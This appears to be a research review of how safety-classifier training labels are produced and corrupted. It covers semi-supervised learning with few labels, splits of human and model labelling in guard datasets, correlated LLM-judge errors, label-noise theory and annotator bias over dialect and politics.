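### Training a safety classifier from 200 or 2,000 labels

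In December 2025, Dinută and colleagues applied FixMatch and two of its successors to safety classification. MarginMatch accepts a pseudo-label only if the model also scored it clearly above the alternatives in earlier rounds of training. MultiMatch gives the model three output layers and trains each one on labels produced by the other two.

The researchers used DeBERTa-v3-base, a model with about 180 million parameters. They drew 200 or 2,000 labelled examples from WildGuardMix, half of them harmful, and treated the rest of the training set as unlabelled.

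Rewording a prompt can remove the part that made it harmful, whereas flipping a photograph of a horse doesn't change what it shows. The researchers therefore compared two kinds of strong augmentation. Backtranslation translates a text into another language and back. In their own safety-specific method, two uncensored language models found the words with a harmful meaning, replaced them with others that kept the intent, and lightly paraphrased the rest.

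| F1 on WildGuardTest | Prompts, 200 labels | Prompts, 2,000 labels | Replies, 200 labels | Replies, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 0.748 | 0.828 | 0.586 | 0.689 |
| FixMatch, backtranslation | 0.746 | 0.846 | 0.610 | 0.693 |
| FixMatch, safety-specific | 0.783 | 0.854 | 0.604 | 0.700 |
| MultiMatch, backtranslation | 0.780 | 0.840 | 0.611 | 0.709 |
| MultiMatch, safety-specific | 0.795 | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.704 |

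Training on all 77,013 prompt labels gave a score of 0.870, and training on all 34,038 reply labels gave 0.721. With 2,000 labels, the best semi-supervised methods closed about two-thirds of the gap to these scores for prompts and slightly less for replies. Adding labels still helped more than adding unlabelled text. Going from 200 to 2,000 labels raised the prompt score by 0.080 without unlabelled text, while adding unlabelled text to 200 labels raised it by 0.047 with the best method.

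Safety-specific augmentation helped most on prompts when labels were scarce. With 200 labels, using it instead of backtranslation raised FixMatch's score from 0.746 to 0.783 on WildGuardTest and from 0.546 to 0.670 on Aegis 2.0. On Aegis 2.0, backtranslation scored lower than using the labelled examples alone (0.642). On replies with 200 labels, backtranslation did better on WildGuardTest, and the researchers attribute this to noisy output from their small rewriting models. They say that their method "highly outperforms backtranslation" on replies with 2,000 labels. MultiMatch did so on XSTest (0.672 against 0.557), but backtranslation had the best reply score on WildGuardTest.

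Semi-supervised training also lowered scores on one test set, OpenAI's moderation prompts. With 2,000 labels, training on the labelled examples alone scored 0.659, while every semi-supervised version scored between 0.579 and 0.630. All the unlabelled text came from WildGuardMix, so the extra training may have fitted the classifier more closely to that dataset's style.

The study measures how well a classifier performs when trained on a few labels, mostly from models. The researchers chose the labelled examples at random, so they did not test whether people should label the disputed ones. Choosing equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts is also easy only when the prompts are already labelled. If 7 percent of real traffic were harmful, as in ToxicChat, a developer would have to label about 1,430 prompts to find 100 harmful ones.

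### Four ways to divide the work

Four recent projects gave people quite different parts of the job.

| Project | First labels | Labels accepted without individual human review | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardZoo | Three models | Those on which all three models agreed | Decided every disputed item |
| DT-Guard | Existing datasets, then one model | Matches between the two, and split votes as "Borderline" | Checked consistent changes of label |
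| Protect | Existing datasets, then one model | Most of the model's changes | Read samples and set rules for applying changes |
| Aegis 2.0 | Twelve annotators | Three-model votes on replies in unsafe dialogues | Labelled whole dialogues |

GuardZoo, the dataset from *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, fits the argument most closely. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku labelled 32,460 conversations. All three models agreed on both safety and the exact harm categories for 20,133 of them (62 percent), and the researchers accepted those labels. Trained annotators decided the other 12,327. Since there were 15 categories and 35 percent of unsafe conversations fell into more than one, many of these disputes may have been about the category rather than safety. The researchers checked the annotators' labels on a pilot batch of 200 conversations and then on random samples every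 day. They describe no similar audit of the labels the models agreed on, although they call the whole dataset "human-annotated".

*DT-Guard* almost reverses this division. A language model, GLM-5.1, relabelled about 1.9 million examples. The researchers kept those whose old and new labels matched and ran GLM-5.1 three more times on the rest. An expert checked the change if all three runs supported it, but if the runs split, the example was labelled "Borderline" without expert review. Skipping review of the split cases saves money, but a model can give inconsistent labels to a clear prompt just because the slang is unfamiliar.

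The pipeline kept 1,121,574 examples, which the researchers cut to 811,897 to balance the dataset. In the steps they describe, only an expert's rejection removes an example, so experts would have had to reject almost 800,000. Other filters probably removed most of those examples. DT-Guard's average F1 was 0.878, against 0.858 for a version of Qwen3Guard twice its size. The experiments vary only the training method and the added intent labels, so they don't show how much the voting or the expert checks contributed.

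*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) gave people a smaller role in preparing data for a classifier of text, images and audio. The researchers found that many labels in public datasets depended on keywords and ignored context, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain and relabel each item. Its labels differed from the originals on 20.9 percent of 48,218 texts. Of these 10,079 changes, 9,738 were from "Failed" (unsafe) to "Passed". After reading samples over several rounds, the researchers allowed changes to the text labels in both directions. They were more cautious with images and kept every original "Failed" label.

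Keyword labels flag many innocent texts, which could explain why nearly all the changes went in the same direction. An overly lenient teacher would produce the same pattern, and Avinash and colleagues report no error rate from their audits that could distinguish the two explanations. The 48,218 texts also include the test set, so Protect's scores partly measure agreement with its own teacher.

Aegis 2.0 divided the labelling by what was being judged rather than by how hard the example was. People labelled the dialogues, with about 74 percent agreement. If they voted a dialogue safe, its reply counted as safe too. Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B labelled the remaining replies by vote. Ghosh and colleagues chose these models and their instructions by how well the resulting labels matched WildGuard's, so GPT-4's judgements may have indirectly influenced the dataset.

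Without the models' votes, the classifier's F1 on replies fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on WildGuardTest and from 0.789 to 0.521 on XSTest. Using a dialogue's label for the reply therefore makes the classifier much worse at judging replies. Ghosh and colleagues never asked the annotators to label the replies separately, so these results don't show that models label replies better than people.

A developer can also look for likely errors without relying on disagreement. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a second model, trained on human-labelled data, predicts which of a language model's toxicity labels are wrong, and people decide those cases. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) deleted training examples with unusually high loss, with no human review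 at this stage. Their classifier's F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat and from 0.83 to 0.87 on WildGuard. But a correctly labelled example of an unusual kind of harm can also have a high loss, and deleting it removes training data for a case the classifier already handles poorly.

### Spending 2,000 human labels on 100,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts, labels from three models, and enough money for 2,000 human labels. Each pair of models disagrees on 10 percent of the prompts. The labels are yes or no, so whenever the vote isn't unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree. This means 15 percent of the prompts are disputed.

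The error rates in this example are invented. The majority label is wrong on 2 percent of the 85,000 agreed prompts and 30 percent of the 15,000 disputed ones, for a total of 1,700 + 4,500 = 6,200 wrong labels. The example assumes for now that people are always right.

| | 2,000 at random | 2,000 disputed | 1,500 disputed and 500 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed prompts checked | 1,700 | 0 | 500 |
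| Disputed prompts checked | 300 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrong labels corrected | 124 | 600 | 460 |
| Wrong labels left | 6,076 | 5,600 | 5,740 |
| Estimated overall error rate (95% confidence) | 6.2% ± 1.1 points | No estimate | 6.2% ± 1.1 points |

Checking only disputed prompts corrects almost five times as many labels as random checking. But the developer learns nothing about the 85,000 agreed prompts, which could contain 850 wrong labels at an error rate of 1 percent or 8,500 at 10 percent. The mixed plan corrects fewer labels but measures the overall error rate about as precisely as random checking. Finding ten errors among the 500 agreed prompts checked would put the error rate for all agreed prompts between roughly 1.1 and 3.6 percent.

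Each part of the mixed sample has to be drawn at random from its own group. If a reviewer picks the 500 agreed prompts that look most suspicious, the error rate among those prompts won't apply to the other 84,500. Reviewing only disagreements has the same problem. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), researchers examined 46 cases in which models and annotators disagreed and found that many of the models' apparent errors were really annotator errors. They could only suppose that both were very rarely wrong together.

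The benefit shrinks quickly if people make mistakes on disputed prompts. If they are right 80 percent of the time, checking 1,500 such prompts reduces the number of wrong labels from 450 to 300. At 70 percent, there is no reduction. The students who labelled the mostly uncertain prompts in AIMS reached a kappa of only 0.55. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined all 91 conversations on which the human and model majorities disagreed about intent, and found two recurring annotator mistakes. One was choosing a single category, such as financial harm, instead of considering each one separately. Buying three labels per prompt would help with careless mistakes, but the budget would then cover only 667 prompts.

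Even with perfect reviewers, each of the three plans corrects less than a tenth of the wrong labels. Human labels are more useful if they also improve the labels on prompts that nobody checks. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tests one way to do this, in which experts label selected disagreements and give their reasons, and a language model uses those reasons to revise the labelling instructions. If better instructions halved the error rate on the 13,500 disputed prompts that the mixed plan leaves unchecked, they would correct about 2,000 more wrong labels.

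A classifier can also learn faster from labels near the decision boundary. In an idealised example in MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, the error after *n* labels falls as 2^(−*n*) when the learner chooses what to label and as 1/*n* when the choice is random. An error of 0.1 percent would then take about 10 chosen labels or 1,000 random ones. The advantage will be much smaller on real prompts, because a wrong label can lead the learner to choose the wrong examples to label next, and people are least reliable near the boundary.

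### When all the models are wrong

The strongest objection to having people label only the items on which models disagree is that models can agree on a wrong label, which no person would then see. The evidence comes from tasks other than labelling data for a safety classifier, but it is consistent enough to worry about. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine were right on 290. If the nine gave the same wrong answer on each of those 51 items, 15 percent of their unanimous answers were wrong.

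Using better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. As models improve, they should make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors could be in labels they agree on.

A larger panel of models can't always replace people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test in which three language models judged 84 cases that an automated judge had got wrong with high confidence. The models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. Twelve of the cases came from a health benchmark, and physicians had been unanimous on all twelve. The models may all have followed the wording of the criterion when the correct label departed from it. A safety policy with an unwritten exception could cause the same problem.

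Some shared errors may be mistakes in the gold labels. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question that all four models answered with D, although the official answer is B. The models could have shared a misconception, or the answer key could be wrong. Someone with the right expertise would have to check.

Requiring every model to agree is much safer than accepting a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so accepting only unanimous answers would have let through wrong answers on at most 1.6 percent of questions, though it would also have sent many more questions to people.

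GuardZoo accepted a label automatically when all its models agreed, but it used only three models. Checking a random 500 of the 20,133 labels accepted this way would have added about 4 percent to the annotators' work. If the annotators had found no errors, the researchers could have said with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 120 of the 20,133 were wrong.

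## How labelling errors pass into the classifier

A labeller who gets 20 percent of labels wrong can, in principle, produce a better training set than one who gets 4 percent wrong, because the effect of errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. With enough examples, a classifier can average out random mistakes, but not those that recur on one kind of text. Even random mistakes do more damage when most of them are in the same direction, such as harmful text labelled safe.

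### Random flips

Suppose a labeller marks harmful prompts as safe at rate *a* and safe prompts as harmful at rate *b*, whatever the prompts contain. Let *p* be the true probability that a given prompt is harmful. For a borderline prompt, *p* could be the share of careful experts who would call it harmful.

A "harmful" label can come about in two ways. Either the prompt is harmful and the labeller catches it, with probability (1 − *a*)*p*, or the prompt is safe and the labeller wrongly flags it, with probability *b*(1 − *p*). Together these give

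P(label is "harmful") = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*

With enough of these labels, a classifier learns this probability instead of *p*. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves the same formula for its own training objective. A classifier normally flags a prompt when the learned probability exceeds one half, which happens when

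*p* > (0.5 − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

If the two rates are equal and below one half, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the errors don't change any decision. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) reaches the same result. If *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.48/0.68, or about 0.71, so the classifier flags only prompts whose true probability of harm is higher than that.

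| True probability of harm | Learned probability if *a* = *b* = 0.20 | Learned probability if *a* = 0.30, *b* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Suppose the novelist's question about poisoning has a true probability of 0.65 of being harmful. A classifier trained on labels with equal error rates correctly blocks it, while one trained on labels with unequal rates lets it through. Yet if 7 percent of prompts are harmful, as in ToxicChat, the labeller with equal rates gets 20 percent of all labels wrong, and the labeller with unequal rates only about 4 percent. The unequal rates change the classifier's decision only for prompts with a true probability between 0.50 and 0.71, but those are the borderline cases that developers already find hardest.

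Label flips that are equally likely in both directions still increase the number of examples the classifier needs. At a rate of 20 percent, they shrink the distance between *p* and one half to 0.6 of its true size, so the classifier needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many examples to learn whether *p* is above or below one half. At 40 percent, it needs 25 times as many.

Random label flips also change the effect of every cut-off other than 0.5. If 20 percent of labels are flipped at random, the classifier's learned probability that a prompt is harmful always lies between 0.20 and 0.80. A writing tool for novelists that blocks only above 0.8 would then never block anything, while a children's homework helper that blocks above 0.3 would block any prompt with a true probability above 0.17.

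A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them simply by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently during training. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proves that this restores the correct decisions. The weight on "safe" labels is (1 − *a* + *b*)/2, which is 0.36 here, and the weight on "harmful" labels is 0.64. Lowering the unweighted classifier's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.36 has the same effect, because the classifier learns a probability of 0.36 for a prompt whose true probability of being harmful is 0.50. On an artificial dataset, the paper's methods reached over 88 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels corrupted.

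Natarajan and colleagues tuned the weight by cross-validation. A developer of a safety classifier could instead estimate *a* and *b* directly by having experts relabel a random sample. Either way, the correction assumes that a labeller who misses 30 percent of harmful prompts overall misses 30 percent in every category.

### When harmful prompts are rare

If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a labeller that catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe ones will produce 90 correct flags and 198 false ones. Only 31 percent of the prompts labelled "harmful" are then harmful, although 97.9 percent of all the labels are right. Catching every harmful prompt would raise the 31 percent only to 34 percent, but reducing false flags to 0.1 percent of the safe prompts would raise it to 90 percent.

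Random false flags harm the classifier less than one might expect from the 31 percent figure. The 9,900 safe prompts have 49 correct labels for every false flag, and the formula above gives the classifier an effective cut-off of 0.55, close to the correct 0.50. But if all 198 false flags fall on 300 prompts about crime fiction, about two-thirds of those prompts have the wrong label, and the classifier will probably learn to block crime fiction.

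Balancing the dataset makes even random false flags harder to average out. If the developer keeps all 288 prompts labelled "harmful" and only 288 of those labelled "safe", about 41 percent of the truly safe prompts in the balanced set are labelled "harmful", up from 2 percent. The shortage of truly harmful examples also makes learning harder. Spread over the 14 harm categories used in BeaverTails, the 90 correctly labelled harmful prompts average about six per category.

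### Three people, or one model asked three times

If three people are each right 80 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384, which add up to 0.896. With five people, the majority would be right 94.2 percent of the time.

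Asking one model the same question three times doesn't correct mistakes it makes every time. Suppose the model misreads a rule that affects 15 percent of prompts, so it always gets those wrong, and on each attempt it also makes random errors on another 5 percent. Its accuracy is 80 percent on a single attempt and 84.2 percent by majority vote of three. More attempts cannot raise it above 85 percent. DT-Guard's pipeline, which ran one model three more times when its label differed from the original, could catch random errors but not a misread rule.

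In Chew and colleagues' terms, collecting repeated labels from one person averages out only passing noise. Collecting labels from several people also averages out each person's lasting tendencies, provided those tendencies differ. Neither method removes errors caused by the item's difficulty.

Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o ten times for each label and took the majority answer. On TruthfulQA, Llama models trained on these labels reached 81.9 percent accuracy, compared with 92.0 percent for models trained on the correct labels. Many errors evidently remained after voting. They don't report results for a single GPT-4o answer, so the benefit of asking ten times is unknown.

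A panel of different models is better than one model repeated, because different models disagree more. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (May 2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small Qwen models labelled BeaverTails replies from the category on drugs, weapons and banned substances. Pairs of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the samples, even when both models came from the same family.

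If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two labellers disagree on it, one of them must be wrong. Each pair's average error rate is therefore at least half its disagreement rate, or 5 to 10 percent. It could be much higher, since mistakes that both models make don't show up as disagreement. According to the paper, the dataset has no detailed labelling guidelines, so some of the disagreement may come from cases that no rule covered.

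The paper also estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data. This is a rough guess that extends a result for five models and one harm category to human annotators and the whole dataset, on the grounds that people disagree about safety more than models do.

### Errors that depend on the content

In the formula for random flips, *a* and *b* are the same for every prompt, but with systematic errors they vary with the text. For the teacher that marks every investment fraud as safe, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 on those prompts, so the learned probability of harm is 0 whatever the true probability is. With ten such examples, the classifier might still treat investment fraud like other fraud. With a thousand, it will have learned the exception well. More data from the same teacher makes the classifier reproduce the teacher's labels more closely, including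 the wrong ones.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows formally that a classifier's learned probabilities depend on where the errors fall as well as on how many there are. The theory commonly requires *a* + *b* to be below 1 for every text, a condition that *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) also uses. Each label then gives the classifier some information about its text, instead of being right only on average.

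That condition isn't enough for correct decisions, though. Suppose a labeller flags only 40 percent of harmful prompts written in slang and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. The labels are still informative, because harmful slang is flagged four times as often as safe slang. But a classifier with a cut-off of one half would let all the harmful slang through. To block a clearly harmful kind of text, the classifier needs labels that are right on that kind of text more than half the time.

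In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) compared random and systematic labelling errors at the same error rate, using science questions rather than a safety task. They trained a weak labeller on only some of the internal features that a language model computes for each question. A student with access to all the features then learned from about 13,000 of the weak labels.

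Because the student had every feature the weak labeller used, it could reproduce the labeller's mistakes exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the labeller. When the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the weak labeller's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the weak labeller's output. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it roughly matched the weak labeller's accuracy.

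On other language tasks, students trained on a weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to copy its errors. When the researchers put all the errors on the longest prompts, an easy pattern to learn, the students began copying them much sooner. When the errors were random, the students often kept improving throughout training. A developer might therefore limit the damage by stopping training early, but would need some trustworthy labels to know when to stop.

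In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (November 2026) measured how much each kind of labelling error harms a classifier. They trained a small model called Laya to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket, and corrupted some of its 2,818 training labels in two ways. Random errors replaced the correct option with any of the others, while "confusable" errors replaced it with the wrong option that models trained on clean labels were most likely to choose.

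| Training labels | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% random errors | −0.2 |
| 20% random errors | −3.4 |
| 40% random errors | −8.7 |
| 20% confusable errors | −7.4 |

Laya reached 86.9 percent with clean labels. When a fifth of the labels had confusable errors, it fell to about 79.5 percent, roughly what it achieved with only 564 clean examples. In this experiment, the confusable errors cancelled the benefit of some 2,250 extra examples. The result for random errors in 10 percent of the labels is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4.

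Each row in the table comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri used the test items to work out which options were most confusable, which may exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of error. The confusable errors also all went to one wrong option, and no run separates the effect of this consistency from the effect of the option being tempting. The experiment is most relevant to safety classifiers that name the type of harm. A classifier that outputs only "safe" or "harmful" has just one wrong option, so the effect of labelling errors depends on which texts get the wrong label.

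Errors by language models seem to follow a pattern. When a second model relabelled Khan and Misri's test items, 16 of its 33 disagreements about which option to choose involved the confusable one. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025), a study of classifying items in a network, language models' mistakes also clustered on a few plausible wrong classes, and classifiers learned less well from labels with these errors than from labels with evenly spread ones.

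*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* provides the closest evidence from safety data, using two artificial labellers. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe for one set of labels and drugs as safe for the other. They then trained a very simple model on each set, using a list of 483 concepts that might appear in a text. The model trained on the first set relied on concepts related to drugs and ignored weapons, and the other did the reverse. A full-sized guard model can almost certainly pick up a labeller's blind spot too, since these much simpler models did.

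### How self-training can correct mistakes

A classifier that trains on its own predictions can sometimes correct labelling errors. If a careless labeller randomly marks 20 of 100 similar requests for a poison dose as safe, a classifier trained on all 100 will probably predict "harmful" for every one. Those predictions are more accurate than the original labels. If the 20 mislabelled requests were instead the ones set in a novel, the classifier could learn that a fictional setting makes the request safe, and training on its predictions would repeat the error.

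Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, prove that retraining a classifier on its own predictions can increase its accuracy when some of the given labels have been flipped at random. They train a simple linear classifier, replace every given label with the classifier's prediction, and train again. In an example with well-separated classes, test accuracy rose from 89 to 97.67 percent. With the same rate of label errors but classes close together, accuracy didn't improve, because the first classifier couldn't separate the wrong labels from the correct ones.

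The proof requires separable classes, independent flips and a flip rate *r* just below one half. For *d* features, the number of examples must also lie roughly between *d*/(1 − 2*r*)², times a logarithmic factor, and *d*²/(1 − 2*r*)². With fewer examples, the first classifier is probably too inaccurate to correct anything, and with more, it has probably already averaged out most of the errors.

Das and colleagues also tried retraining only on examples where the model's prediction matched the given label. For a small language model that classified news articles, this improved accuracy by 11.7 percent, but the researchers had added the label errors at random to protect privacy. A classifier that had learned its teacher's mistake about investment fraud would agree with the teacher's wrong labels, so this filter would keep them.

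Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, drop the assumption that errors are random. In their theory, two texts are neighbours if small changes, such as rewording, can connect them. Training fits the pseudo-labels while also pushing the model to treat neighbours alike, much as FixMatch does. The guarantee has three conditions:

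- The pseudo-labels are wrong on less than a third of each class.
- The wrongly labelled texts are well connected to the rest of their class. Any group of them, however chosen, has a neighbourhood at least *c* times its own size, with *c* above 3.
- Few texts have neighbours in the other class. The share of texts whose true label can change under a small edit is at most μ.

The best model under this training objective then satisfies

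error ≤ [2/(*c* − 1)] × (error of the pseudo-labels) + [2*c*/(*c* − 1)] × μ

If *c* = 6, μ = 1 percent and the pseudo-labels are wrong on 10 percent of each class, the error is at most 6.4 percent (4 + 2.4). If μ = 3 percent, the limit is 11.2 percent, which is higher than the pseudo-labels' error rate, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. Safety prompts could easily fail the condition that μ is small. For example, deleting "in Minecraft" from "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" is a small edit that can change the correct label.

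Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher that always gives the same text the same label, which is closer to how a language model or a fixed rule behaves. They prove that a student can correct such a teacher if wrongly labelled texts have many correctly labelled neighbours and the student gives most texts the same label as most of their neighbours. Under these conditions, a student that copies a mistake also gets many of the correctly labelled neighbours wrong.

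One test of this used film reviews. The teacher called a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. It mislabelled 11 percent of the negative reviews it covered, but the student was wrong on at most 4 percent of them in five runs. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33 percent of the time and the student did no better, with an error of up to 35 percent. The measured connection between correctly and wrongly labelled reviews was also weaker for positive reviews (0.50) than for negative ones (0.85).

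The choice of student also affects whether the teacher's errors are corrected. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could fit the teacher's labels perfectly by checking for "incredible" and "horrible", and would then correct none of the teacher's errors. Their student used features from a pretrained language model, which place reviews with similar meanings close together.

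Applied to safety, the theory suggests that a student could correct a teacher that is fooled by a particular word. If the teacher allows any request for a poison dose that includes "hypothetically" but blocks the same requests without that word, a student that treats the two versions alike will tend to block both. The student probably couldn't correct a teacher that misses all investment fraud, because rewording a fraud prompt only produces another mislabelled prompt.

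### Why ICM's labels beat random errors

Labels from internal coherence maximization (ICM) worked better as examples in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors, which seems to contradict the idea that random errors do the least harm. Wen and colleagues ran this comparison to check whether ICM worked well only because their Llama models could tolerate some errors.

Their explanation is that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task, and this could be true even of the wrong labels.

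Another possible explanation is the number of examples. Averaging out random errors takes a lot of data, and a prompt holds little. On Alpaca, the task closest to safety, the prompts had room for about 160 examples. If 15 percent of those were wrong at random, 24 examples would contradict the correct pattern. The student models in Burns, Izmailov and colleagues' experiments could average over about 13,000 examples. If this explanation is right, ICM's advantage over random errors would shrink or reverse with a larger training set.

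ICM's errors may also fall on different examples from random errors. ICM probably makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous examples, where a wrong label misleads the model less and the official answer may be doubtful. Random corruption also reverses the labels of obvious examples. A fairer control would reverse only labels that the model finds hard to predict, and repeat the comparison with fine-tuning on sets of different sizes. Until someone runs this control on safety prompts, the result is weak evidence that self-generated errors are harmless in a guard model. If ICM's mistakes are the ones the model would have made anyway, they would do little harm in this test but still remain in the finished classifier.

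## What people, teachers and self-labelling models get systematically wrong

A classifier learns the mistakes its labeller makes repeatedly on one kind of text, so a developer needs to know which texts each labeller tends to get wrong. Many of these mistakes occur because the labeller's idea of harm differs from the deployer's policy. Annotators judge by their own sense of what is offensive, a teacher model applies the policy its developers trained into it, and a model that labels its own data follows whichever distinction pretraining made most prominent.

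### Dialect and the label "offensive"

The best-documented human bias concerns African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for toxic language. They used software to estimate, from each tweet's words, how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first set (24,783 tweets) and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the second (99,996 tweets).

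These correlations don't prove that the workers were biased. The first collection began with a search for about 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, so its tweets were not typical of either dialect. What the classifiers did with the labels is more telling. Sap and colleagues trained one on each collection and compared its mistakes on the two dialects:

| Mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
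|---|---|---|
| First collection: wrongly labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection: wrongly labelled "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second collection: wrongly labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: wrongly labelled "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The first row counts tweets that the workers had not called offensive, so the classifier exaggerated the pattern in their labels. In the "none" rows, both classifiers made the opposite mistake and missed more of the bad tweets in white-aligned English (in the second collection, bad tweets include spam). On 56 million other tweets, the classifiers flagged African American English more than twice as often as white-aligned English.

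Classifiers can also misjudge slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews a 2021 test in which four classifiers judged sentences such as "We fought hard for queer rights." They got only about 18 to 40 percent of these harmless uses right but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. This is probably because training data contains plenty of harmless swearing and few reclaimed slurs. If so, more examples from the groups that use them this way should help, provided the labellers understand the usage.

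### The annotator's politics

In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51), as did conservatives (−0.37).

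The results on dialect were much weaker, though the paper's abstract gives them similar prominence. Participants with more racist beliefs rated the dialect posts as only slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09) and not significantly more offensive. Black and White participants found these posts about equally offensive. In a second experiment, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, conservatives did rate dialect posts as more offensive, but the annotator's race again made no difference. So hiring more Black annotators would probably not have removed the dialect penalty on its own.

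*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of raters' identity on a larger scale. An African American pool, an LGBTQ pool and a control pool that was neither rated the same 25,500 news comments. Each comment received five ratings from each pool. On about 12 percent of comments, the average toxicity rating from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71 percent mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed.

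The differences went in both directions and were mostly small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and not significantly different from those of the African American pool. The largest gap was on threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. With only five raters per pool, two random groups would also differ by a full point on some comments, so the 12 percent overstates the effect of identity.

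The newest evidence comes from *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), in which 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election, with three workers per post. Workers further to the political right applied the label "hate speech" more often (a correlation of about 0.14) and "speculation" slightly less often (−0.07). Ideology was most strongly related to "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

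Only six of the 34 workers called themselves conservative, and three were Republicans. The statistical tests treated about 3,000 judgements as independent, although each worker made dozens of them. One unusually strict conservative could therefore account for much of the difference on hate speech. The study's definition of hate speech also covered false statements that damage a person's reputation, so partisans had more to disagree about than they would under a rule on slurs.

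*Annotators with Attitudes* asked people for their own reactions, so a written policy should narrow these differences. It may not eliminate them, because the workers who labelled the tweets in the 2019 study had also received definitions.

### What instructions and diverse panels repaired

Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect changed whether they labelled it offensive. In an experiment on 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues showed some annotators the likely dialect of each tweet and asked them to treat it as a clue to the author's race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, these annotators answered "yes" 33.1 percent of the time, compared with 42.5 percent for those who weren't told the dialect. With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", the average was 0.44 rather than 0.55.

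The experiment shows that instructions can change labels, but it doesn't show that the new labels are correct. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Finding out whether the instructions corrected the bias or overcorrected it would require speakers of the dialect to judge the same tweets.

*Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) asked annotators how other people would judge an item, which reduced the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' labels. The method suits political disagreements better than misunderstandings of dialect, because if most people misread a phrase, an annotator who predicts their answers correctly will repeat the misreading.

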